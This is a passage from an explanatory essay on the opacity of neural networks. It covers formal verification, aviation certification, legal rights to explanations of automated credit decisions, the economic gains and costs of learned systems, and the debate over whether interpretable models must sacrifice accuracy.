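The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from a few hundred weights to 138 million, compared with about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main part of the competition. It proved that the property held in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

The figure of 138 million somewhat overstates what the solvers can handle. It comes from a single image-recognition network, VGGNet-16, which had only 18 test cases. The easiest allowed one pixel of a photograph to change, and the hardest allowed changes to the whole image. Amazon's Ergo has about 8,000 times as many weights as VGGNet-16. Language models are transformers, and the two networks in a benchmark for testing solvers on image transformers had fewer than 80,000 weights each. Their makers deliberately kept them small because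 transformers are hard to verify.

Settling 94% of the cases does not mean that a solver would succeed on 94% of networks from ordinary use, because people choose the cases to suit the competition. One contributor, Konstantin Kaulen, started from six image networks that he had trained to be easier to verify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it could not decide 2,994 of the 60,000. One of the networks classified 85.4% of the images correctly, and for 60.3% of the images the solver could also prove that the answer would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255 of its range.

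Solvers are ordinary programs and have bugs too. A late bug in one tool, Agate, contributed to 955 incorrect or unsupported results. The winner had one such result, and Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers used the language model Claude to write it over two months. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every solver to output a proof that another program can check, so that nobody has to trust the solver.

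### Why nobody can prove that a network recognises pedestrians

The ACAS Xu properties are possible to state because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A car's camera supplies only pixels. To prove that a network, $f$, recognises every pedestrian, a solver would have to show that

$$\text{for every image } x,\quad P(x)\ \Rightarrow\ f(x) = \text{pedestrian}.$$

Here $P(x)$ is an exact test of whether an image shows a pedestrian, and nobody has written one. It would have to count someone in a wheelchair and a child half hidden behind a van, but not the person on a bus advertisement. If engineers could write $P$ as a program, they could put that program in the car and would hardly need the network. The missing specification prevents this proof, not opacity, so a pedestrian detector made entirely of readable code would have the same problem.

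Researchers prove narrower statements instead. Most often, they take one image that a person has labelled and prove that no change below a certain size will alter the network's answer. This rules out some surprising failures on images very similar to that one, but it doesn't cover the next photograph, which may be completely different.

Another method uses a second network to restate the problem in terms of measurable quantities. In one of the competition's benchmarks, one network generates a picture of a vehicle from a chosen distance and four other numbers that vary the scene, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The solver then tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance for every input within a small range. A proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, and does not establish that a real vehicle at that distance would look like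 any of them.

A benchmark for text has a similar limitation. It uses questions such as "Am I talking to a robot?", which a chatbot may have to answer honestly. Its makers reworded each question in several ways, converted every version into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A solver can prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. But a user may choose a wording that falls outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that converted the sentences into numbers.

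### Approving software for aircraft

Regulators must decide whether to allow a system into service even when nobody can prove it is safe. Testing alone can't show that the most critical aircraft systems are safe enough. Under European and US guidance, a catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for $n$ hours without failing, and conditions stay the same, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$ per hour. Showing a rate below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

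Aviation authorities therefore also examine how developers build the software. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for software on board aircraft, developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to trace the code back to the requirements. For example, one requirement might be that the software gives a warning below 500 feet if the wheels are still up.

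```python
if altitude < 500 and not wheels_down:
    sound_warning()
```

A reviewer of a conventional program can point to lines of code and ask which requirement they serve, or start with a requirement and ask where the program meets it. The developers have to justify or remove any code that serves no requirement.

A network that finds the runway in a camera image also has requirements, such as how often it must succeed in daylight at a given distance. But a reviewer can't trace any one of its weights to a requirement. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledged that developers may not be able to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, as they do for conventional systems.

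EASA proposes to make up for the missing links with evidence about the data and training. Developers would state the conditions in which the system should work and show that the data represent them. They would also have to explain how they collected, selected and labelled the data, test the system on unusual cases, and watch for declining performance in service. EASA suggests that a tool may not need approval if its results are fully and independently checked. For example, an opaque network could then suggest a design, provided a conventional program checked every part of it.

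EASA also asks for explanations, but only at a level that suits the purpose. A pilot may need to know when a runway detector is unreliable, and an investigator may need a record of what it detected. Neither has to know what each unit in the network does. EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has suitable training, a clear responsibility and a realistic way to take over.

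These ideas are still proposals. EASA published its first draft specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second set would follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its broader technical guidance for a ten-week consultation. It extended this draft to cover reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which a system may operate with little or no human intervention.

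The US Federal Aviation Administration set out a similarly gradual approach in a 2024 roadmap. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before entering service from those that keep learning in use. The distinction matters for approval because a fixed network flies with the same weights that the evidence covers, while a network that keeps learning may soon differ from the one the authority examined.

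### An explanation for a customer in Vienna

A pilot can work with a system she can't fully explain if it has proved reliable. But an applicant rejected by a company wants to know why it rejected her, and she can't learn that from the system's good average record.

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet, which told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), its judgment, describes what an expert in Vienna thought she should receive. His list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people would get the same value. He also wanted the company to supply other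 scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check its account.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what EU data protection law requires a company to tell a customer about an automated credit assessment. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court suggested that the company might tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

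This duty applies to decisions that a computer makes without real human involvement. A credit score can count as such a decision even when another company acts on it, if that company "draws strongly" on the score. The Court decided this in 2023, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

A company with an opaque network can easily meet part of this duty. Suppose an applicant scores 52 and needs 60. The company can change one fact about her at a time and run the network again. If two more years at her present address would have raised her score to 61, the company can truthfully tell her so, even if nobody knows how the network reached either score. She can then dispute her address history if the company has it wrong.

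The duty to describe the principles actually applied is harder to meet. A list of changes that would have altered one score doesn't state the rule that produced it, and an after-the-fact explanation may get that rule wrong. The expert's list suggests that the Austrian score came from a formula with a value for each factor, which a company could explain in a page. The ruling does not establish what explanation a court would accept for a network with millions of weights. Disclosing the code of a readable program wouldn't automatically satisfy the law either, since most customers would learn nothing from it.

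### The AI Act and American credit notices

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when an organisation relies on one of the Act's listed high-risk systems, such as one that assesses creditworthiness or selects job applicants, for a decision that seriously affects someone. The affected person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

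The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so Article 86 will probably have little practical effect until then.

An employer can describe a network's role without being able to read its weights. It might say that the network ranked 300 applications and a manager read the top 20, and give the manager's reasons for choosing among those 20. But the manager never read the other 280 applications, so the main elements of the decision about them lie in the network. The employer has the same difficulty giving those applicants reasons as a company that uses an opaque credit score.

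In the United States, a lender that rejects an application must send an *adverse-action notice* that either gives its specific reasons or tells the applicant that she can request them. The lender might say that her income was too low for the amount she wanted to borrow, but it can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. The reasons must be the main ones and must accurately describe factors the lender considered, though it doesn't have to explain how or why each factor counted against her. These duties come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, so they apply even if a regulator withdraws its separate guidance on algorithms.

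An American notice can therefore be much shorter than the explanation the EU's Court described, and the law does not forbid lenders to use opaque models. The difficult part is choosing the right reasons. With a readable points system, a lender can see where an applicant lost the most points. With a network, it might use SHAP to rank the factors, but the ranking depends partly on what the method treats as a typical applicant. If the notice cites an applicant's income when her payment history lowered the score more, she may spend a year trying to earn more and be turned down again.

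## What learned systems earn and save

Organisations put up with opacity when a learned system earns or saves them enough money. It can automate a task that nobody managed to program, do a task better than a conventional program does, or make software cheaper to build or run. A system doesn't always bring all of these gains. Stockfish's first neural network, for example, improved the engine's play but took longer to run than the hand-written evaluation.

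### Translation, which nobody programmed well

Programmers did write translation software, using dictionaries and rules of grammar, but they kept running into exceptions. The English word "bank" is *banque* in French if it means the business and *rive* if it means the side of a river. A programmer could make the computer choose *rive* whenever a nearby word has to do with water. That rule would work for "we had lunch on the bank of the river" but not for "the bank closed for a week after its cellar flooded". A bilingual person chooses correctly without being able to list the rules, which is another example of Polanyi's paradox.

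In 2016, Google's translation service used a phrase-based system, which had learned from existing translations which phrases tend to correspond and built sentences by joining phrases. Google then replaced it with a neural network. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that the network made roughly 60% fewer translation errors on several popular language pairs when people rated the translations side by side. On some tests, it came close to the accuracy of an average bilingual translator.

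Since both systems had learned from examples, the 60% doesn't measure the gain from giving up hand-written rules. The new system was also somewhat less transparent. An engineer could look up a phrase in the old system and find its possible translations with a probability for each, but a neural network has no such entries.

General language models now translate too. WMT is a yearly contest for translation systems, and the University of Amsterdam's 2026 entry used language models for all 23 of its translation directions. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model writes a translation and repeatedly tries to improve it, producing several candidates. A model then compares every pair of candidates, and the overall winner becomes the entry. Eight candidates require 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 comparisons for each piece of text.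 The team found this clearly better than scoring each candidate separately, but it takes much more computation.

The quality of such translations is harder to establish. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ranked the contest's entries by automatic scores. They warned that these scores may favour systems that generate several translations and use a similar score to pick one, and said that human judgements would replace the ranking. The contest's 2024 findings are titled "The LLM era is here but MT [machine translation] is not solved yet". *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) cites those findings and describes an open system for an Amazonian language that has far less translated text to learn from than French.

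### Two ways to forecast the weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a conventional program and a neural network side by side. The conventional program, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. ECMWF trained the neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2018 and then on more recent data, according to *MAUSAM* (2025). AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. It then repeats this from its own prediction, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 rounds.

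The results below come from ECMWF's February 2025 announcement of the first operational version of AIFS (ECMWF, 2025), its later report *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, and *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026). An *ensemble* is a set of slightly varied forecasts, here 51, whose spread indicates how uncertain the weather is.

| Comparison | AIFS measured against the physics-based system |
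|---|---|
| Single forecast, including the tracks of tropical cyclones | Up to 20% better |
| Ensemble forecast | Up to 25% better |
| Temperature about 16 km up | Worse |
| Height of ocean waves, medium range | About 10% less error |
| Energy to make a forecast | About 1,000 times less |

The figures of 20% and 25% are the best results, not averages. For waves, the new forecast is roughly as accurate as the old one was about a day closer to the event. ECMWF's newsletter also describes learned forecasts as "less jumpy", meaning that the prediction for next Saturday changes less from one forecast to the next.

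These comparisons depend on what the forecasts are checked against. Forecasters often use an *analysis*, an estimate of the weather that combines observations with a recent short forecast from IFS. An analysis can share some of IFS's errors, which makes IFS look better than it is. Early in the forecast period, the AIFS ensemble seemed less skilful when ECMWF used analyses, but not when it used measurements from weather stations and balloons. The weakness at 16 km shrank but did not disappear when ECMWF checked the forecasts against balloon measurements.

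ECMWF says the AIFS ensemble is over 10 times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. The energy saving is larger than the speedup because the physics-based system uses far more hardware at once. If a forecast uses a thousandth of the energy in a tenth of the time, it draws a hundredth of the power.

The saving applies only to making the forecast. AIFS still needs an analysis as its starting point. The physics-based system, a written program, produces that analysis, so ECMWF can't yet switch it off. Suppose a weather service uses 40 units of energy on the analysis and 60 on the forecast. A network that needs a thousandth of the 60 brings the total down from 100 to 40.06, a saving of about 60%, compared with 99.9% on the forecast alone. ECMWF saves less than that because it still runs the physics-based forecast as well. AIFS also learned from data that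 the physics-based system had helped to produce, as *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains, so ECMWF could not have built AIFS without that system.

AIFS also produces less detail than the physics-based forecast. Its grid points are about 30 km apart rather than 9 km, so a narrow Alpine valley falls between them. It forecasts in six-hour steps, and a thunderstorm can form and die out within one step. This gap may narrow, since developers are building regional networks with finer grids. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) reports that one of these, Bris, makes a ten-day forecast in two to three minutes on a single graphics processor and already beats physics-based systems on temperature. The paper still calls IFS the operational backbone of European forecasting for this range.

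Opacity is a relatively small problem in weather forecasting because forecasters soon find out whether they were right. ECMWF can score thousands of forecasts in a few weeks without knowing why the network made any of them. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so the average accuracy of its decisions is harder to check.

### How much of the gain reaches the accounts

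*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey. At companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling up AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own), up from 27% a year earlier. Across organisations of all sizes, 37% of respondents credited AI with some increase in operating profit, about the same share as the year before.

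The 37% measures belief in a benefit, unlike the 40%, which measures use. A manager who thinks AI added 0.1% to profit counts the same as one who thinks it added 10%. Only about 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and also called its impact significant. But 80% of people who used AI in their jobs said it made them more productive. AI could make employees more productive without adding much to profit if they use the time they save for work that brings in no extra money. The survey can't show whether this happened, because McKinsey recorded opinions and did not measure anyone's output.

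*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured output at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their *pull requests* (proposed changes to a program). The average developer's monthly number slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

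AI may not have caused all of this. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes in colleagues' output over the same months. For example, if a developer's output grew by 75% while that of comparable colleagues grew by 20%, the factor due to AI would be 1.75/1.20, or about 1.46. The researchers' main estimate is also an increase of 46%, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average increases of only about 14% and 18% after adoption, and neither was clearly different from zero. But those methods may understate an effect that grows with experience.

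The company's monthly spending on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. In April 2026, this came to about $19 per pull request, which is cheap compared with an engineer's time. He and his colleagues checked whether people had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, and found that the typical pull request had become larger. They had no measure of what the added code was worth to the company or its customers.

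Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the gain at stages closer to the customer, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The table combines their results with further figures from MIT Sloan's summary.

| Stage | Change with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Changes saved to the code | Up to +180% |
| Projects | +50% |
| Releases | +30% |
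| Total use of apps in four app stores | No increase |

The researchers attribute the decline from one stage to the next to work that people still have to do. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that AI is a poor replacement for the human part. A simple formula with the same elasticity is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac12 A^{-3} + \tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

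where $A$ is the coding that AI speeds up, $H$ is human work such as deciding what to build and testing it, and $Y$ is finished software. All three start at 1. If $A$ rises by 180% to 2.8 and $H$ stays the same, $Y$ rises only to 1.24. Even unlimited coding would raise it to no more than 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption made here to keep the example simple, but the formula shows how a large gain on one task can produce a modest gain overall.

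The app-store result is the least encouraging, since new apps have no benefit if nobody uses them. But it covers only public apps, and companies write much of their software for their own staff.

### What AI companies' revenue measures

Customers are paying for learned systems. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the first nine months of 2026 it reached $33.24 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion, with an operating loss of $567 million that quarter after a profit in the second. The 2026 figures are probably unaudited, as partial-year results normally are.

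OpenAI's figures are less firm. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* puts the company's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in September 2026. That figure scales up a short period to a full year, so OpenAI did not take in $50 billion, and no auditor has confirmed the number. Earlier reports had put it at $70 billion. Investors had heard that revenue was up 70% and applied this to a starting figure of $40 billion, using a method that suited Anthropic's accounts but not OpenAI's.

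Share prices are a guide to what investors expect companies to earn, and investors can disagree widely. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a price that valued the company at around $2 trillion. The research firm New Constructs had estimated its value at $150 billion.

Even audited revenue would not measure the benefit to society. Suppose that a system is worth $V$ to its user, who pays $R$ for it, that it costs the seller $C$ to provide, and that it does $H$ of harm to other people. The user gains $V - R$, the seller gains $R - C$ and the others lose $H$. Adding these together gives

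$$(V - R) + (R - C) - H = V - C - H.$$

The payment $R$ cancels because it only moves money from one party to another. A traveller who uses a free translation app to explain an allergy to a waiter may benefit greatly, yet the app's maker earns nothing. Conversely, a company may pay for an AI system for a year before concluding that it was useless.

Revenue from learned systems can also replace someone else's income. If a publisher pays £2,000 a year for machine translation instead of £10,000 to a translator, the software company receives £2,000 and the publisher saves £8,000, but the translator loses £10,000. Whether society gains depends on what the translator does with the time and whether readers get a worse book. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build it with coding agents. Some of the money now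 going to AI companies may therefore have previously gone to other software companies.

### When opacity pays for the firm

A firm that chooses an opaque system keeps the extra profit but may bear only part of the cost of its errors. Suppose a lender earns £3 million more a year, before counting errors, with a neural network than with a readable points system. The network's extra errors do £4 million of damage, of which £1 million falls on the lender as bad loans and £3 million on people it wrongly refuses. The lender is £2 million better off, but society as a whole is £1 million worse off. This can happen without any dishonesty at the lender, because the £3 million of harm to applicants never appears in its accounts.

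Some of the burden can fall on other people in the same firm. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated tools did more of the reviewing. People still approved about half of all pull requests without comment, but the share on which they wrote comments fell from 39% to 21%. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, so quality hadn't suddenly collapsed. But this measure misses defects that nobody has noticed yet, and someone other than the programmer who saved time may have to repair them.

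AI-generated code is as readable as any other code, but that helps only if somebody reads it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code that people wrote, and a separate finding that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review at all. In open AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that AI-written changes typically received human review less often, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for it.

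Competition is another reason to accept opacity. Suppose two companies can each release a powerful network now or spend a year studying it first. The table shows each company's profit in billions, with company A's first.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| A releases now | 12, 3 | 6, 6 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by releasing now, and the same is true for B. So both release and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had waited. A binding agreement between them would solve the problem, but if only one promised to wait, it would just lose customers to the other.

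Anthropic's recent behaviour fits this pattern. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down so that safety work and interpretability could catch up. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang) reports that the company then released Claude Opus 5.5 to keep pace with OpenAI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that AI could develop beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control", as Mint reports in *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

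### Pressure in the other direction

If a court made the lender in the example pay for £2.5 million of the £3 million in damage to applicants, the lender would lose £0.5 million a year by using the network, and the points system would become the better choice. The strength of this pressure depends on whether applicants can prove their case. Opacity may protect the lender, because an applicant can't point to the faulty rule, but it can also hurt the lender, which may be unable to show that it had a proper reason for refusing. Developers face legal risks too. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other companies, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. No court had ruled on the claim when he wrote, so the case shows only that the risk exists.

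Regulation can take effect before anyone is harmed. A lender that uses a network and has to give applicants specific reasons must spend some of the £3 million on finding them. The rule applies to its competitors too, so complying doesn't put the lender at a disadvantage.

Large customers can insist on test results, error logs or notice before a model changes. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which gives them this kind of bargaining power. ECMWF's newsletter also reports approval of the information ECMWF has published on how its learned forecasts behave, which helps users decide when to trust them. People using a free app have no such bargaining power, and neither do rejected loan applicants, who are not the lender's customers.

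### Tasks with exact rules

A written program is usually the better choice when people already know the exact rule. In payroll, the rules come from the law and the employment contract. If a country taxes monthly pay above £1,000 at 20%, a short program can calculate the tax.

```python
def tax(pay):
    return 0.20 * max(0, pay - 1000)
```

A network could learn to calculate pay from old payslips, but the employer would gain nothing. Getting 99.9% of cases right would be excellent for recognising photographs, but for an employer with 2,000 staff paid monthly, it would mean 24 wrong payslips out of 24,000 each year. A conventional program, once correct, applies the same rule to everyone, and an employee who disputes her tax can check it with a calculator.

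Changes in the law make the difference larger. If the rate rises to 21% in April, a programmer changes 0.20 to 0.21 and sets the date it takes effect. Payslips from before April don't show the new rate, so the network can't learn it until somebody produces new examples, and the easiest way to do that would be to write a conventional program.

The same reasoning applies to bookkeeping, where the two sides of every entry must match to the penny, and to bank transfers, interest calculations and vote counting. Most of these tasks also need a record that an auditor can follow. Running a few lines of code costs almost nothing, whereas about 20% of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

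Many jobs contain both kinds of task. An accounts department could use a network to read the amounts from photographs of crumpled receipts, a task nobody can describe in exact rules, and a written program to add them up and work out the tax. If the total looks wrong, a clerk can compare the amounts with the receipts to see whether the network misread any. The department could even ask a language model to write the tax program. An accountant and a programmer could check the resulting ordinary code once, and the department could run it every month without using the model again until the law changed.

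## Whether better performance requires less transparency

Organisations would not have to accept opacity if they could train a readable model that predicts equally well. An *inherently interpretable model* is a learned model restricted to a readable form, such as a short list of rules or a sum of plotted curves. Training still sets its numbers, as it does for a neural network. Whether such models must be less accurate also matters to lawmakers. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a policy paper the foundation now marks as out of date, recommended that the law enforce transparency, among other principles. Such a law would do little harm where a readable model predicts as well as an opaque one, but it would lead to missed diagnoses or bad forecasts where the readable model is less accurate.

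### Breiman's grades and Rudin's reply

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that accurate prediction generally requires methods more complex than simple, interpretable functions. His main example was the *decision tree*, which predicts an outcome from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about a case. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A *random forest*, which he invented, trains many trees on random variations of the data and combines their predictions by vote. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, since nobody can follow that many trees at once.

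In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her strongest claim is about *structured data*, or tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or number of past arrests. On such data, she writes, complex and simple models often perform about equally well once the columns are properly prepared. She accepts that some high-stakes task might need a complete black box, but she had not encountered such a task in her work on health care, criminal justice, electricity supply and finance.

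Breiman said that better performance "generally" requires less transparency, and Rudin denies that it "necessarily" does, so both could be right. They still disagree about what a developer should expect at the start of a project. Rudin thinks many comparisons are unfair, and asks whether anyone would test a decision-tree method from 1984 against a deep network from 2018 and blame interpretability for the difference. Breiman built his single trees with that 1984 method, which he helped invent. It chooses a tree's questions one at a time, whereas some newer methods search for the best possible small tree.

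Her own best example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included engineers' free-text notes and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. Different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% when the team ran them on one fixed version of the data. The team improved performance much more by reading the models, noticing that something looked wrong, correcting the data and training again. The most accurate models at the end were sparse, meaning that they used few variables. In a project like this, readability improves accuracy. A contest on a fixed dataset can't show that because nobody can correct the data.

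Breiman himself noticed that many very different models often fit the same data about equally well. The neural networks that differed only in their random seed were a troubling case of this, because nobody knew which one to trust. Rudin concludes more hopefully that a large collection of equally good models probably includes a readable one. That gives developers a reason to look for one, but they may not find it.

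### Three rules for predicting an arrest

COMPAS is a proprietary system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 pieces of information to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Rudin reports that three short rules predict new arrests just as accurately. An algorithm called CORELS learned these rules from data, though they look as if a person might have written them.

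```python
def predict_arrest(age, male, past_offences):
    if 18 <= age <= 20 and male:
        return True
    if 21 <= age <= 23 and 2 <= past_offences <= 3:
        return True
    return past_offences > 3
```

A defendant's lawyer can see that the first rule counts a 19-year-old man with no record as a risk, but not a 19-year-old woman with no record. The lawyer may well consider this unjust, and can argue about it in court because she knows the rule. The judge can also see that the rules ignore how serious the current crime is. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores it too, and judges are supposed to allow for it themselves, but many may not know this.

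The shorter model is also less exposed to typing mistakes. If a clerk gets 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 entries is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} = 0.73.$$

For the three entries that the rules need, it is about 3%.

However, this comparison is weak evidence about deep learning. People can't inspect COMPAS because a company keeps it secret, and Rudin adds that the company could hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy. The two models may also be equally accurate because the outcome is hard to predict from the available data. If a new arrest depends mostly on events that haven't happened yet, a complicated model can't predict it much better than a simple one.

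### The asthma rule

The best-known dangerous rule found by reading a model came from a study of pneumonia patients. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural networks, describes the study in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), written with Yin Lou and others. The best network ranked patients by their risk of dying with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for *logistic regression*, a simple weighted sum converted into a probability.

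Another member of the project had trained a model made of readable rules, and one of the rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. The hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

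The network had learned from the same patients, so it had probably picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They therefore recommended logistic regression for use with patients, despite its lower score.

Caruana and his colleagues later returned to the problem with an *additive model*, which gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results:

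$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{asthma}) + f_3(\text{blood pressure}) + \dots$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, $b$ is a constant and each $f$ is a curve that can take almost any shape during training. A doctor can see from the age curve on its own where the risk starts to rise. A second version adds terms for selected pairs of variables, which a doctor can view as coloured grids. The researchers tested both versions on data covering 14,199 patients and 46 variables.

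| Model | Readable? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (many small trees added together) | No | 0.849 |
| Sum of curves | Yes | 0.854 |
| Sum of curves and pairs | Yes | 0.858 |

The last model scored about the same as the old network, which reached 0.86, although the two scores come from separate experiments. Logistic regression improved from 0.77 in the earlier experiment to 0.843 in the later one, a larger difference than any in the table. So its simplicity can't fully explain why it originally did worse than the network, and how the data was prepared probably mattered a good deal.

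The additive model learned the asthma pattern too, but a doctor can see and change it. Suppose the asthma term is −0.5, which multiplies the odds of dying by $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61. A patient whose risk would otherwise be 10% then gets a prediction of 6.3%. If the doctor sets the term to zero, the prediction returns to 10%. If she wants to raise the prediction further, she needs medical knowledge, because the data contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. Deleting the asthma column before training would be less reliable, because the model could pick up the same pattern from another column, such as the patient's medication.

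This correction would probably reduce the model's AUC slightly, because the test patients with asthma also received intensive care. A developer who chose models by test score alone would therefore reject the safer version. Some of the measured accuracy lost by making a model more transparent may be of no use for the actual decision.

### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), questions whether medicine should insist on readable models. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and still don't fully understand why lithium steadies people's moods. Medicine has also suffered from convincing explanations that turned out to be wrong. London would therefore rather have careful evidence that a system is accurate for a specific use than an account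 of how it works.

He is right that an explanation is no substitute for evidence that something works. But evidence for a drug usually comes from a randomised trial, in which researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others and compare the results. The pneumonia network's high score came from records of patients whom doctors had already treated, so it did not measure what would happen if hospitals acted on the predictions. A trial could have measured that, but some asthmatic patients might have died before anyone saw the problem. Someone who could read the rule was able to object before any patients were sent home because of it.

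Aspirin's molecule also stays the same from year to year, while a hospital's supplier may retrain its network twice in a year. The old trial then didn't test the version the hospital is using. London's standard could still work for a network with fixed weights and a narrow use, if the hospital repeats the evaluation after every change.

### When a sum of separate effects is enough

An additive model does well if each variable has much the same effect whatever the values of the others. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use a measure of how far this is true of a given model, $f$:

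$$R^2_{\text{add}} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } (f - f_{\text{add}})^2}{\text{variance of } f}$$

Here $f_{\text{add}}$ is the closest sum of separate effects. If the measure is 1, the additive version reproduces the model perfectly.

The bank's model that scores loan applicants by income and payment record is small enough to work through. Suppose the four kinds of applicant below are equally common.

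| Applicant | Bank's score | Best sum of separate effects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| High income only | 50 | 57.5 | −7.5 |
| Clean record only | 30 | 37.5 | −7.5 |
| Both | 90 | 82.5 | 7.5 |

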